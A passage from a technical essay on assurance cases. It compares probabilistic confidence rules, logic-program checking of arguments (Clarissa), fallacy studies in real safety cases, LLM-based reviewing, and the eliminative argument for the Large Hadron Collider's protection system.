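confidence in safety = 0.9 × [1 − 0.04 × (1 − c)]

The 0.9 is the confidence that the engineers have eliminated the listed hazards. An incomplete list can reduce it by no more than 4%, because in the network, an incomplete list is still probably adequate. Zhao and colleagues call their table of probabilities for this "very arbitrary". Graydon and Holloway's printed inputs don't quite match their results. They print 85% for whether the missing information was obtainable, but their results require 20%. With 85%, the pessimistic figure would be 74.7%, which is still absurdly high for somebody with no faith in the list.

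Other counterexamples depend on details of a single method. In the SERENE method, the analyst can use one node to describe how often failures happen and another to describe how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. In one, the worst failure is among the rarest, and in the other it is the most common. Multiplying each failure's frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a risk of about 1 for the first system and a million for the second, but the network is identical for both.

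Nair and colleagues' method uses a questionnaire to judge, among other things, whether a hazard log is trustworthy. The questions cover whether a different person checked the log and whether there is information about the staff's competence. A log can get the highest rating even if two incompetent engineers checked each other's work, because records of their incompetence count as information about competence.

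### How much the counterexamples prove

A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might be accurate enough in most cases, and they don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are mistaken. They argue that a method's proponents have to show that typical analysts get trustworthy results with it, which would take experiments or historical studies.

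Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. For one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge arguments on a five-point scale. The students' judgements typically differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as a student's repeated judgements of the same argument differed from each other. However, Graydon and Holloway point out that Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to calibrate the method and to test it. For the other, the questionnaire method, researchers surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

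The weakness also appears with ordinary inputs, so it can't be dismissed on the grounds that no reviewer would overlook 0.1% confidence in a hazard list. In the formula above, lowering the confidence in the list from 85% to 50% reduces the result only from 89.5% to 88.2%, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

Graydon and Holloway also found practical obstacles. Nobody has identified a trustworthy source for the input probabilities. The questionnaire method adds at least 51 elements to the argument for each item of evidence, which could be unmanageable in a case with thousands of items. Few papers explain what an assessor should do with the resulting confidence figure, so a reader who gets 80% can't tell whether that is enough. Practitioners also seem unconvinced. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that only one of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study had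 a positive opinion of quantitative methods, and that person had used Bayesian networks.

### Soundness first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work on Assurance 2.0 included two rules for carrying confidence upwards. One multiplies the confidence in the subclaims, and the other adds up the doubts, which gives Adams's bound. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. Both give very low figures for the top claim of any sizeable case and largely ignore the shape of the argument, so a case with 20 leaf claims gets much the same result whether its author arranges them in two layers or five.

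Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to Graydon and Holloway is mainly about the order of work. In their view, other methods rely on one calculation to determine whether an argument holds together, whether objections defeat it and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first resolve the defeaters and decide whether the argument is sound, and they calculate confidence only if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby used the same order in their earlier report on assessing confidence, where they note that it avoids some of the difficulties of using probabilistic methods alone.

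If 19 subclaims are strong and one is very weak, the assessors can't accept the weak one as true. The claim above it is then unsupported, and they stop calculating confidence until somebody repairs the case. The same applies if the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate what their method would have given for Zhao and colleagues' example. The method multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, the result is 76.5% if the assessors are 85% sure the list is complete and 89.9% if they are 99.9% sure. With Graydon and Holloway's 0.1%, it would be 0.09%.

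This deals with the extreme counterexamples, but it relies on the assessors' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their new one, aren't very sensitive to a single weak subclaim among many. If the assessors wrongly accept such a subclaim, the calculation may not reveal the mistake.

### Diverse, partitioned and cumulative subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method is based on the observation that authors split claims for different reasons. Logically, every step requires all its subclaims to be true. But to calculate confidence, they ask how much of the doubt about the parent claim each subclaim removes, and how these reductions overlap.

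*Diverse* subclaims support the same claim in different ways. Testing might make an assessor 95% sure that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis might make the assessor 90% sure of the same thing. If the two approaches go wrong independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

*Partitioned* subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and the assessor has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the respective subclaims. The method takes the weighted average:

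0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%

*Cumulative* subclaims build on one another, so each matters only if the earlier ones are true. The assessor multiplies the confidence in the first by the confidence in the second given the first, and so on. For one AI system, estimates of 48%, 81% and 56% give a combined confidence of about 22%.

The table applies these rules and the older ones to three subclaims with confidence c1 = 0.90, c2 = 0.85 and c3 = 0.80. The corresponding doubts are d1 = 0.10, d2 = 0.15 and d3 = 0.20.

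| How the subclaims are related | Formula | Confidence in parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | c1 × c2 × c3 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (c1 + c2 + c3) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × c1 + 0.3 × c2 + 0.2 × c3 | 0.865 |
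| Contained (one subclaim covers all that the others do) | largest of c1, c2, c3 | 0.90 |
| Diverse | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | 0.997 |

In the cumulative row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third given the first two. Bloomfield and Rushby's values are all correct except the weighted average, which, as printed, swaps the weights of the second and third subclaims and comes to 0.86.

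With the same three numbers, the doubt about the parent claim can be 45% or 0.3%, depending on which row the assessor chooses, so that choice needs at least as much scrutiny as the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby address this by adding a side-claim, for example that the subclaims are diverse and independent, and multiplying the result by the confidence in the side-claim.

Multiplying can be too harsh. If the assessor is only 90% sure that testing and code analysis are independent, the 99.5% becomes 89.6%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But testing doesn't stop working when the code analysis turns out to share its weaknesses. If confidence in that event falls back to 95%, the combined figure should be

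0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 99.1%

Multiplying doubts can also overstate confidence. Suppose the assessor was already 80% sure, before seeing any evidence, that the program had no unreachable code. That opinion is part of both the 95% confidence from testing and the 90% from code analysis, so multiplying the doubts counts it twice. In odds, the assessor starts at 4 to 1. Testing alone raises the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 4.75, and code analysis alone raises them to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the two results are independent once we know whether the program has unreachable code, the combined odds are 4 × 4.75 × 2.25 = 42.75 to 1, or 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% from multiplying the doubts.

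The weighted average gives the right answer if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the parent claim is that the system will cope with it. But many safety claims are that the system copes with *every* situation it may meet. All three subclaims then have to be true, so confidence in the parent claim can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the three, and may be as low as 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.80 − 2 = 65%, whereas the weighted average gives 90.5%.

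Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their weighted average is arithmetically the same as Yamamoto's. To discuss the objection about dividing hazards, they take two subclaims held at 95% and 50%, whose plain average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a real argument divides naturally into parts and a smaller part would have less evidence behind it. Their own weights are a better answer. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, its ten parts carry a twentieth each, and the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

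### An average that exceeds its premises

Bloomfield and Rushby use the plain average in an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The three subclaims with confidence figures are that the program passed its tests (97%), the specification is correct (99%) and the test oracle is correct (92%). They average these to get 96% for the top claim.

The probability that all three subclaims are true is at most 92%, the probability of the weakest. It is at least 100 − 3 − 1 − 8 = 88%, by the sum of doubts, and would be 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.92, or about 88.3%, if the subclaims were independent. So the figure for the top claim is higher than the probability that its premises are all true, however they depend on each other.

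The average is the wrong rule here, because Bloomfield and Rushby reserve it in their own table for subclaims that partition the risk. A specification, an oracle and a test result are not separate parts of the risk, since the argument needs all three to be right. They say that the calculation assumes independent subclaims, and they then use a Bayesian network because these subclaims are not independent. But even if the subclaims were independent, the right rule would be the product.

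Still, 96% need not be too high. The program may be correct even if the oracle is not. Given a deductive step, the probability of the top claim is

P(premises all true) + P(some premise false) × P(program correct if some premise is false)

For confidence to reach 96%, the program would have to be correct in half to two-thirds of the cases in which a premise is false, which seems modest. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network with the fallible oracle, the program is already 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tests it. The average does not depend on this starting confidence, so it would be near the right figure only by luck.

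The step is still valid, because a deductive step requires only that the premises be enough for the conclusion, which can also be true for other reasons. But those reasons are outside the argument. Here the premises account for 88% to 92% confidence in the conclusion, and any confidence above that has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the developers' past record. Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps because a reviewer can't examine an unstated doubt, and the same objection applies to unstated grounds for confidence.

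The rule for diverse subclaims departs further from the 2015 proposal, in which Rushby held that items of evidence add up but subclaims don't. Under the new rule, subclaims about testing and code analysis do add up, and each still counts if the other fails. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the logical assessment requires both subclaims to be true, while the calculation counts each on its own, as if either were enough. They defend this difference because logic and probability serve different purposes. An author who wants the two assessments to agree could treat the test results and the code analysis as two items of evidence for one leaf claim, as Rushby's original rule would suggest.

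The difference matters when someone uses the number in a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a formula for the overall risk:

risk = P × risk if the argument is correct + (1 − P) × risk without the argument

P is the probability that the argument is correct. In the testing example, the premises limit it to 92%, so P should be no higher than that. The chance that the program is fine even if the argument is wrong belongs in the second term, as part of the risk without a correct argument. An assessor who put 96% into the formula would count that chance twice. If the risk is 0.001 with a correct argument and 0.1 without one, the formula gives about 0.005 for P = 0.96 and about 0.013 for P = 0.88.

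*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the absolute values that the older calculations gave for higher claims, and recommended using them only for comparison. In their revised 2026 report, they likewise give priority to logical and dialectical assessment, and recommend the numbers for weighing cost against confidence and for checking how evenly confidence is spread across a case. Comparisons can still mislead if two authors classify the same kind of step differently.

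### A claim held at 60%

The "soundness first" rule works best when each subclaim is either well supported or hopeless. Suppose instead that we have 95% confidence in each of 19 subclaims and 60% in the last. The plain average is 93.3%, but the probability that all 20 are true can't exceed 60%, and it is about 23% if they are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably reject the claim at 60% if the threshold were near 95%. The case would then stop there, as it did for the incomplete hazard list. But they give no general threshold, and they allow lower ones for less critical systems, where they also consider the numbers most useful. If the threshold were 55%, the claim would count as true in the logical assessment, and the average would nearly hide the low confidence in it.

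Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to expose claims that the assessors were less sure of than the others. But anyone who looks at all 20 numbers can see the 60% without doing any calculation. The sum of doubts and the product would both indicate a problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend these older rules as supplements for finding places to examine more closely.

The claim at 60% could also be classed as uncertain, a third value alongside true and false. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use these three values in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both the source and the method are trustworthy. Otherwise it is uncertain, unless somebody can justify treating it as an assumption, for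 example because the operator can detect when it stops being true.

If one necessary subclaim is uncertain and the others are true, the parent claim is also uncertain. A false subclaim can make the parent claim false, but a false or uncertain side-claim makes it uncertain, because the reviewer no longer knows whether the step from the subclaims to the parent claim holds.

Hafver and colleagues apply this to software that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the software finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The test results are good, but the experts in the test also worked from photographs, and they might find more cracks in a physical inspection. Nobody has resolved that defeater, so the top claim remains uncertain despite the good results, whereas an average would have hidden the problem.

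The drawback is that the method can't distinguish a case with one uncertain claim from a case with fifty. Hafver and colleagues tolerate this because they think nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains in it. Converting their rule into probabilities could show which uncertainties matter most, but they warn against it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on a real case.

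A three-valued logic also doesn't help with the 20 leaf claims at 95%. If the evidence for each is strong enough to call it true, the logic makes the top claim true, and the result no longer shows the small doubts, just as with Rushby's threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to count minor residual doubts, such as warnings from a code analysis tool that need human review: "10 might be OK, but not 100." It makes sense to do the same for leaf claims that have passed the threshold, and the sum of doubts provides such a count, though a pessimistic one.

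## Checking a safety argument with logic software

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to settle whether an argument is sound before anyone calculates confidence in it. In a case with hundreds of claims, that means looking for unsupported claims, contradictions and unanswered objections. Computers are good at this kind of search if someone first puts the argument into a form they can process.

### From a diagram to a logic program

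Clarissa is a prototype set of tools for Assurance 2.0. Honeywell leads the project, with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas, and the American defence research agency DARPA funds it. The tools extend ASCE, Adelard's program for drawing assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes the part of Clarissa that checks the content of a case as well as its layout.

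The example is a case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies a drone, in this case on autonomous surveillance missions. The case argues that the software has three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the developers specified the right behaviour, the software does what they specified, and nothing else in it causes harm.

For each claim, the author writes an ordinary sentence and fills in separate fields for its object, property and environment. In "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", the object is the software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the intended environment. Typing these entries is tedious, so Murugesan and colleagues added a language model that extracts them from the sentence, though they call this support limited.

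A plug-in then translates the case into a logic program. Evidence becomes a fact, each argument step becomes a rule, and the top claim becomes a query that the program tries to derive from the facts and rules. In simplified form, the rule for the claim above is

C30 AND S30 IMPLIES C29

C29 is the claim that the software is fit for purpose, C30 is the subclaim that it has the overarching properties, and S30 is a side-claim about using those properties to show compliance. If a reviewer attaches a defeater, the rule gains the condition that the defeater doesn't hold.

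The reasoning engine, s(CASP), works backwards from the query and treats anything it can't derive as false. If the query fails, the user runs the opposite query and gets a tree of reasons for the failure, such as unresolved defeaters.

### What the program looks for

Murugesan and colleagues define six kinds of check:

| Check | What the program looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | Support all the way up to the top claim, with no unresolved defeater | The query about the top claim |
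| Correct use of theories | Everything that a reusable theory requires | A theory of static analysis, applied to ArduCopter |
| Consistency | Contradictory properties of one object | "No vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the properties that a claim needs | DO-178C test conformance needs passed tests and two kinds of coverage |
| Completeness | The same property for every object of one type | A finished process for every assessment |
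| Compatible theories | Theories that don't belong together | Level C requirements testing with Level A code coverage |

People have to write most of the rules behind these checks. Murugesan and colleagues return to Holloway's case for Tim, the college student who would drive his friend Jon to a game, and imagine that one of Tim's testimonials mentions a minor road incident, which contradicts the claim that Tim has never had an accident. The program can detect the contradiction only if somebody has entered the incident as a property and written a rule that the two properties conflict.

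In the ArduCopter case, the completeness check found that the case contained no statement that the process was complete for the security assessment. Because the engine treats missing statements as false, this result could mean that the engineers left the assessment unfinished or that the author forgot to record its completion, and somebody should find out which. Murugesan and colleagues also show a failed adequacy check in which innocuity is missing, but only to explain what the output looks like. They report "positive feedback" from people who write and evaluate cases, but they don't count the errors that the software found or compare it with manual review.

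### What a successful query establishes

The plug-in writes a rule for every step in the diagram, so the program *assumes* that the subclaims imply the claim and works out what follows. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly treat interior steps as axioms once people have accepted them. The remaining logic is elementary, since the top claim follows if the facts at the bottom are in place and every rule above them applies. A successful query shows that the steps fit together, but someone who knows about drones still has to read the written justification for the relevant step and judge whether the overarching properties make a drone's software fit for purpose.

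The print shop's guillotine shows how little the program may notice. Its rule is

B AND E AND H IMPLIES S

where B is the subclaim about the blade, E the one about electric shock, and H the side-claim that these are the only ways to injure the operator. The shop enters evidence for all three and the query succeeds. The blade can still throw off splinters, so H is false and the operator may lose an eye. If a reviewer records the splinters as a defeater, the query fails, but the reviewer had to think of splinters first.

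The shop could even delete H. The plug-in would then write the rule B AND E IMPLIES S, and the query would succeed again. The plug-in translates inductive steps into implications, just as it does deductive ones, unless somebody adds a rule that inductive steps need a side-claim.

Software can do more when the claims themselves have a mathematical meaning. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) uses a template by Viger and colleagues for splitting a claim about a set D into claims about smaller sets X1 to Xn. The resulting argument is sound if the smaller sets cover the whole of D:

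D ⊆ X1 ∪ X2 ∪ ... ∪ Xn

Suppose the guillotine accepts stacks of paper up to 80 mm thick, and the shop has one subclaim for stacks up to 40 mm and another for stacks from 41 to 80 mm. A computer can find the gap between 40 and 41 mm from the numbers alone. Subclaims about hazards, though, must cover everything that could injure the operator, and a computer can check them only against a list that somebody types in. If the shop takes both the list and the subclaims from the same hazard analysis, they will match even if the analysis missed a hazard such as splinters.

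*Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes a similar division for programs written by AI. A language model produces a tree of claims explaining why its program is adequate. A solver checks whether each group of subclaims implies the claim above it, and other tools try to verify the claims that have no subclaims. Here the solver can reject a step, because it has to prove the implication instead of accepting it as a rule taken from the diagram. But the proposal allows claims containing terms that the solver doesn't interpret, and for those claims the solver can check only the form.

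### The authority of a proof

Putting an argument into logic may make it look better than it is. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), illustrates the danger with a fictional Desert Bank. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that all banks are next to rivers, a logic program correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The program treats both uses of "bank" as the same term, although a person would see at once that the word has two meanings.

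Real ambiguities are harder to spot. Suppose engineers measure a task running without interruptions and find that it takes at most 250 milliseconds. The argument uses this figure to derive that the task meets its 300-millisecond deadline. The arithmetic is right and the test report supports the figure, but in service other tasks interrupt this one. Graydon gives this kind of false assumption as a reason why people must see how the argument uses a premise, and can't just check each premise separately and leave the rest to a computer.

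In 2010, Rushby hoped that calculation would save expert reviewers' time for the parts that need experts. In 2013 he wrote that evaluating a safety argument "can – and should – largely be reduced to calculation". He also suggested that reviewers could explore a case by removing an assumption and seeing where the proof fails. He called these proposals speculative and asked for experiments.

Graydon looked for such evidence by searching four digital libraries for formal safety and security arguments. The searches produced 72 candidate papers, from which Graydon, working alone, selected 20 that proposed formalising at least part of an argument. The proposals ranged from fixed rules for drawing diagrams to complete proofs in symbolic logic. Their claimed benefits included less work, easier searching, fewer mistakes in filling in standard argument patterns, and automatic detection of faulty reasoning.

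Six of the 20 papers claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None offered substantial evidence that it would, or even that there was a problem formalisation could solve. According to Graydon, only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

Formalisation can also make a safety case harder to understand, because the case has to inform managers, operators and mechanical engineers, many of whom can't read symbolic logic. If the notation causes them to misunderstand the case, it could lead to more dangerous mistakes than the checking prevents. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who developed a later proof-based tool, also accept that assurance cases are mainly for people to read.

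This criticism applies less to Assurance 2.0's rule about deductive steps than to Clarissa's logic programs because, as Graydon points out, an argument in ordinary English can be deductive. ASCE keeps the English sentence alongside the formal fields. This helps human readers, but it can also introduce errors because the sentence and the fields may not mean the same thing, and the program uses only the fields.

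Graydon also objects that replacing "the engineers identified hazards adequately" with "the engineers identified all hazards" makes a step deductive but only moves the unavoidable induction elsewhere, which is what Rushby intends.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Just one of the 20 papers tried to show that faulty logic is common in real cases. It cited the study that Rushby also uses to support deductive steps. In this 2006 study, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One supported flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, another a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third a unified air traffic system for Europe. Two of the researchers read them independently, noted every piece of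 reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list:

| Safety case | Pages read | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

(Reader A had marked a third error in the radioactive waste case, but the two later agreed that the reasoning was fine.)

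The two readers found few of the same errors, partly because they marked repeated errors differently. In the vertical separation case, one bad inference occurred 15 times. B marked every instance, while A marked four and then ignored the rest. Counting that inference once leaves 31 separate errors, of which A found 24 and B found 12, with five found by both. A missed seven of the 12 errors B found, so there were probably others that neither noticed.

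The sample is too small and selective to show how common fallacies are, and both air traffic cases were preliminary, but the kinds of error are informative. The two readers sorted the 45 errors into seven kinds. Graydon points out that none of these is strictly a *formal* fallacy, meaning one that remains visible when meaningless symbols replace the words. An example of a formal fallacy is arguing that the beam must be broken because the blade has stopped and the blade stops whenever the beam is broken. A proof checker would reject this argument. The readers instead found irrelevant premises, ambiguous words, missing evidence and conclusions about a whole drawn from its parts.

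In the vertical separation case, four premises supported a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of them was about the design's validity. The others stated that somebody had *specified* various aspects of the training. If an author put all four into a rule, a logic program would accept it.

### What a reviewer can dispute

Someone who favours deductive steps can reply that a *person* should find exactly these errors more easily in a deductive argument. The reviewer of the training claim would ask whether a training programme could be fully specified and still be bad. It could, so the three premises about specification don't help to guarantee the conclusion.

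In the whole-airspace case, the authors argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but they didn't mention controllers handing aircraft from one region to the next. Assurance 2.0 would require a side-claim that whatever holds for each region holds for the whole airspace. An author who had to write that claim might notice the problem, and if not, a reviewer would have an explicit claim to dispute.

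This benefit doesn't require translating the whole case into symbols. *PLACIDUS* (2024) notes that formally verifying that every step in a case is deductive takes a lot of work. Viger and colleagues' templates are a compromise. Somebody proves once under what conditions a common kind of step is valid, and people writing safety cases reuse that result while writing most of the case in words.

*PLACIDUS* illustrates such a step with model checking, in which software explores the possible behaviour of a model of the system. The claim about the system needs four subclaims: the model represents the system, the formal specification expresses the intended property, the software found no violations, and the checking procedure is sound. An author with only a successful result might write down the third and forget the others. A template includes all four, but filling it in doesn't establish whether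 the model represents the system.

Graydon accepts that formalisation may force authors to state explicitly that certain premises support a conclusion, but adds that it can't validate such statements. Both sides can therefore agree on what the software does. Only an experiment could settle whether an explicit side-claim makes reviewers more or less critical.

### Do reviewers find more errors?

No known experiment has shown that reviewers find more errors in deductive arguments than in inductive ones. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but these were meant to test whether their list of fallacies helps reviewers. When Graydon proposed measuring how many formal fallacies people miss, how long they take, and how well readers from different professions understand formal and informal versions of an argument, nobody knew how good people were at spotting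 formal fallacies in safety arguments.

Every practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) named review as a way to gain confidence. Twelve of them (63%) had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One said the best method was a big open discussion between several reviewers and the case's authors. The interviews do not show how many errors these methods catch.

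Language models would make comparisons easier, since a model can review the same case hundreds of times. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four review criteria and three instruction styles, which produced 960 reviews in total.

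The models could find real gaps. In a case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 found that nothing supported the claim that the designers had mitigated the risk of an overdose. But the models sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist, and failed to list all the duplicate labels when instructed to, which a few lines of ordinary code could do perfectly. Their assessments of the cases' quality also differed. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

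Step-by-step instructions made the reviews more informative. For one criterion, GPT-4.1's average rating improved from 3.6 to 1.6, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Yu and colleagues varied the instructions, not the logic of the arguments, so this result doesn't support structured review. They had no list of known errors to compare the reviews with, and one co-author rated all 960 reviews. The four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

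Other work with language models leaves the same gap. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, one on cruise control and the other on a protection system at CERN. Human reviewers rated each defeater's components as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. A defeater can score highly even if the engineers had already dealt with the problem, so the scores don't show how many real flaws the model found. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds such approaches promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether there was any science behind the enthusiasm and, according to Yu and colleagues, concluded that a definite answer needs more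 research.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two versions of one safety case, one with deductive steps and explicit side-claims and one without, and plant the same errors in both, such as an overlooked hazard or a test on the wrong version of the software. They would then randomly assign each reviewer to one version and count the planted errors found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Some of the planted errors should make a side-claim false even though the evidence for it looks sound, because the form of a proof might either prompt reviewers to question such a claim or discourage them from doing so.

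## The Large Hadron Collider's protection system: an argument built by removing doubts

In eliminative argumentation, the people who write an argument also look for objections to it, a task usually left to reviewers afterwards. They list reasons why a claim might be false and try to eliminate them one by one. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) presents a case of this kind for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva. Most industrial cases are confidential, so this one is a rare chance to see how much effort such an argument takes and what it reveals.

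### How the collider protects itself

The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. Wenninger (2016), in *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*, reports a record 140 megajoules stored in one beam, about the energy released by 33 kilograms of TNT. A stray beam can wreck parts of the machine, so the protection system has to detect the problem and steer the beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds, less time than a particle takes to complete five laps.

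About 4,000 monitors around the ring detect stray particles and raise an alarm within 80 microseconds. An interlock system collects "permits" from about 200 connections and, if any permit disappears, triggers the dumping system within 120 microseconds. The dumping system waits for a gap between the particles, then uses magnets to deflect the beam into the graphite, which takes up to 178 microseconds. A fourth subsystem supplies values the others need, such as the beam's energy.

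The worst cases add up to 80 + 120 + 178 = 378 microseconds, so the system meets its limit if these figures are right and nothing else causes a delay.

The top claim of the case is that the protection system protects the collider against damage from beam losses. This claim doesn't cover needless shutdowns, so a system that dumped the beam every minute could satisfy it. CERN engineers Filippini, Dehning and colleagues also say, in *Reliability Assessment of the LHC Machine Protection System*, that no component should unduly hinder operation with unfounded dump requests.

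### Listing and eliminating doubts

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this idea to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*. They look for three kinds of doubt, which they call defeaters. Rebutting defeaters are reasons why a claim might be false. Undermining defeaters are reasons to doubt the evidence, such as a test on the wrong prototype. Undercutting defeaters are circumstances in which the premises of a step are true but its conclusion is still in doubt.

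The method is meant to counteract confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

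In an example from *Eliminative Induction*, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence consists of an expert review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues identify six specific doubts about this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an outdated design.
- The review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
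- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

They treat the first four doubts as eliminated and write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". A clean log supports the claim only by eliminating doubts, much as a passed test is weak evidence if a faulty program would also have passed.

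An author could go on raising doubts forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, which is again a matter of judgement.

### Why 8 out of 10 is not 80%

Goodenough and colleagues stress that such a score "is not a fraction" and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. For example, suppose an engineer thinks of ten faults that would each stop the light beam on the print shop's guillotine from protecting the operator's hand, and rules out eight of them. The score is 8|10, but the brake might still wear out between inspections or sunlight might still blind the sensor, and either fault would leave the hand unprotected.

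The same score of 8|10 can go with very different probabilities that the protection works, even if the list is complete and the engineer was right to rule out the eight faults. If each of the two remaining faults has a 1% chance of being present, the probability is at least 98%. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, it is only 25%.

The score also depends on how finely the engineer divides the doubts. If "dirt on the sensor" is one of the eight and the engineer replaces it with eleven kinds of dirt, all ruled out, the score becomes 18|20. The fraction has risen from 80% to 90%, although nobody has learned anything new about the guillotine. Graydon and Holloway found the same problem in several methods that calculate confidence from lists of hazards.

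Even 10|10 means only that no *identified* doubt remains. If nobody has thought of a loose wire, it isn't on the list.

Goodenough and colleagues are therefore more interested in the remaining doubts than in the total. In the keypad example, 4|6 is less useful than knowing that the keypad should be tested with typical users in typical conditions. The CERN team likewise lists the unresolved doubts in its case and doesn't report a score for the top claim.

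### The same step under the deductive rule

One claim in the CERN case is that the interlock system notifies the dumping system of a lost permit in less than 100 microseconds. The team challenges this claim with four defeaters, one for each foreseeable way the message could be blocked or delayed. The first is that damage to the permit loop, the circuit that carries the signal, could interfere with the message. The team answers that the loops are redundant and fail safely, because a damaged line carries no signal and the dumping system dumps the beam when it receives none.

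Write T for the claim about the 100 microseconds and D1 to D4 for the four defeaters. If the team eliminates all four, the step is

NOT D1 AND NOT D2 AND NOT D3 AND NOT D4 SUGGESTS T

It is inductive because something else might delay the message. If the team can't eliminate D4, it marks D4 as residual, and a reader can see that this doubt about T remains.

Some inductive steps also carry a confidence grade. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a doubt that a sorting routine has a defect. Under one rule, code inspection and unit tests together resolve this doubt with moderate confidence, and a second rule raises the confidence to high if a formal proof is added. The proof isn't available yet, so the author can claim only moderate confidence. The grades come from engineering judgement, and Diemert and colleagues ask authors to explain them. A reviewer can read the explanation, but it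 doesn't measure the gap in the step, which was Rushby's objection to inductive steps.

To make the CERN step deductive, an author has to add what is missing. It isn't enough that each of the four failures would make the message late. A power cut makes a lamp go dark, but a lamp can be dark without a power cut. The author needs the reverse, that a late message always has one of the four causes:

NOT T IMPLIES D1 OR D2 OR D3 OR D4

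Call this side-claim H. The step then becomes

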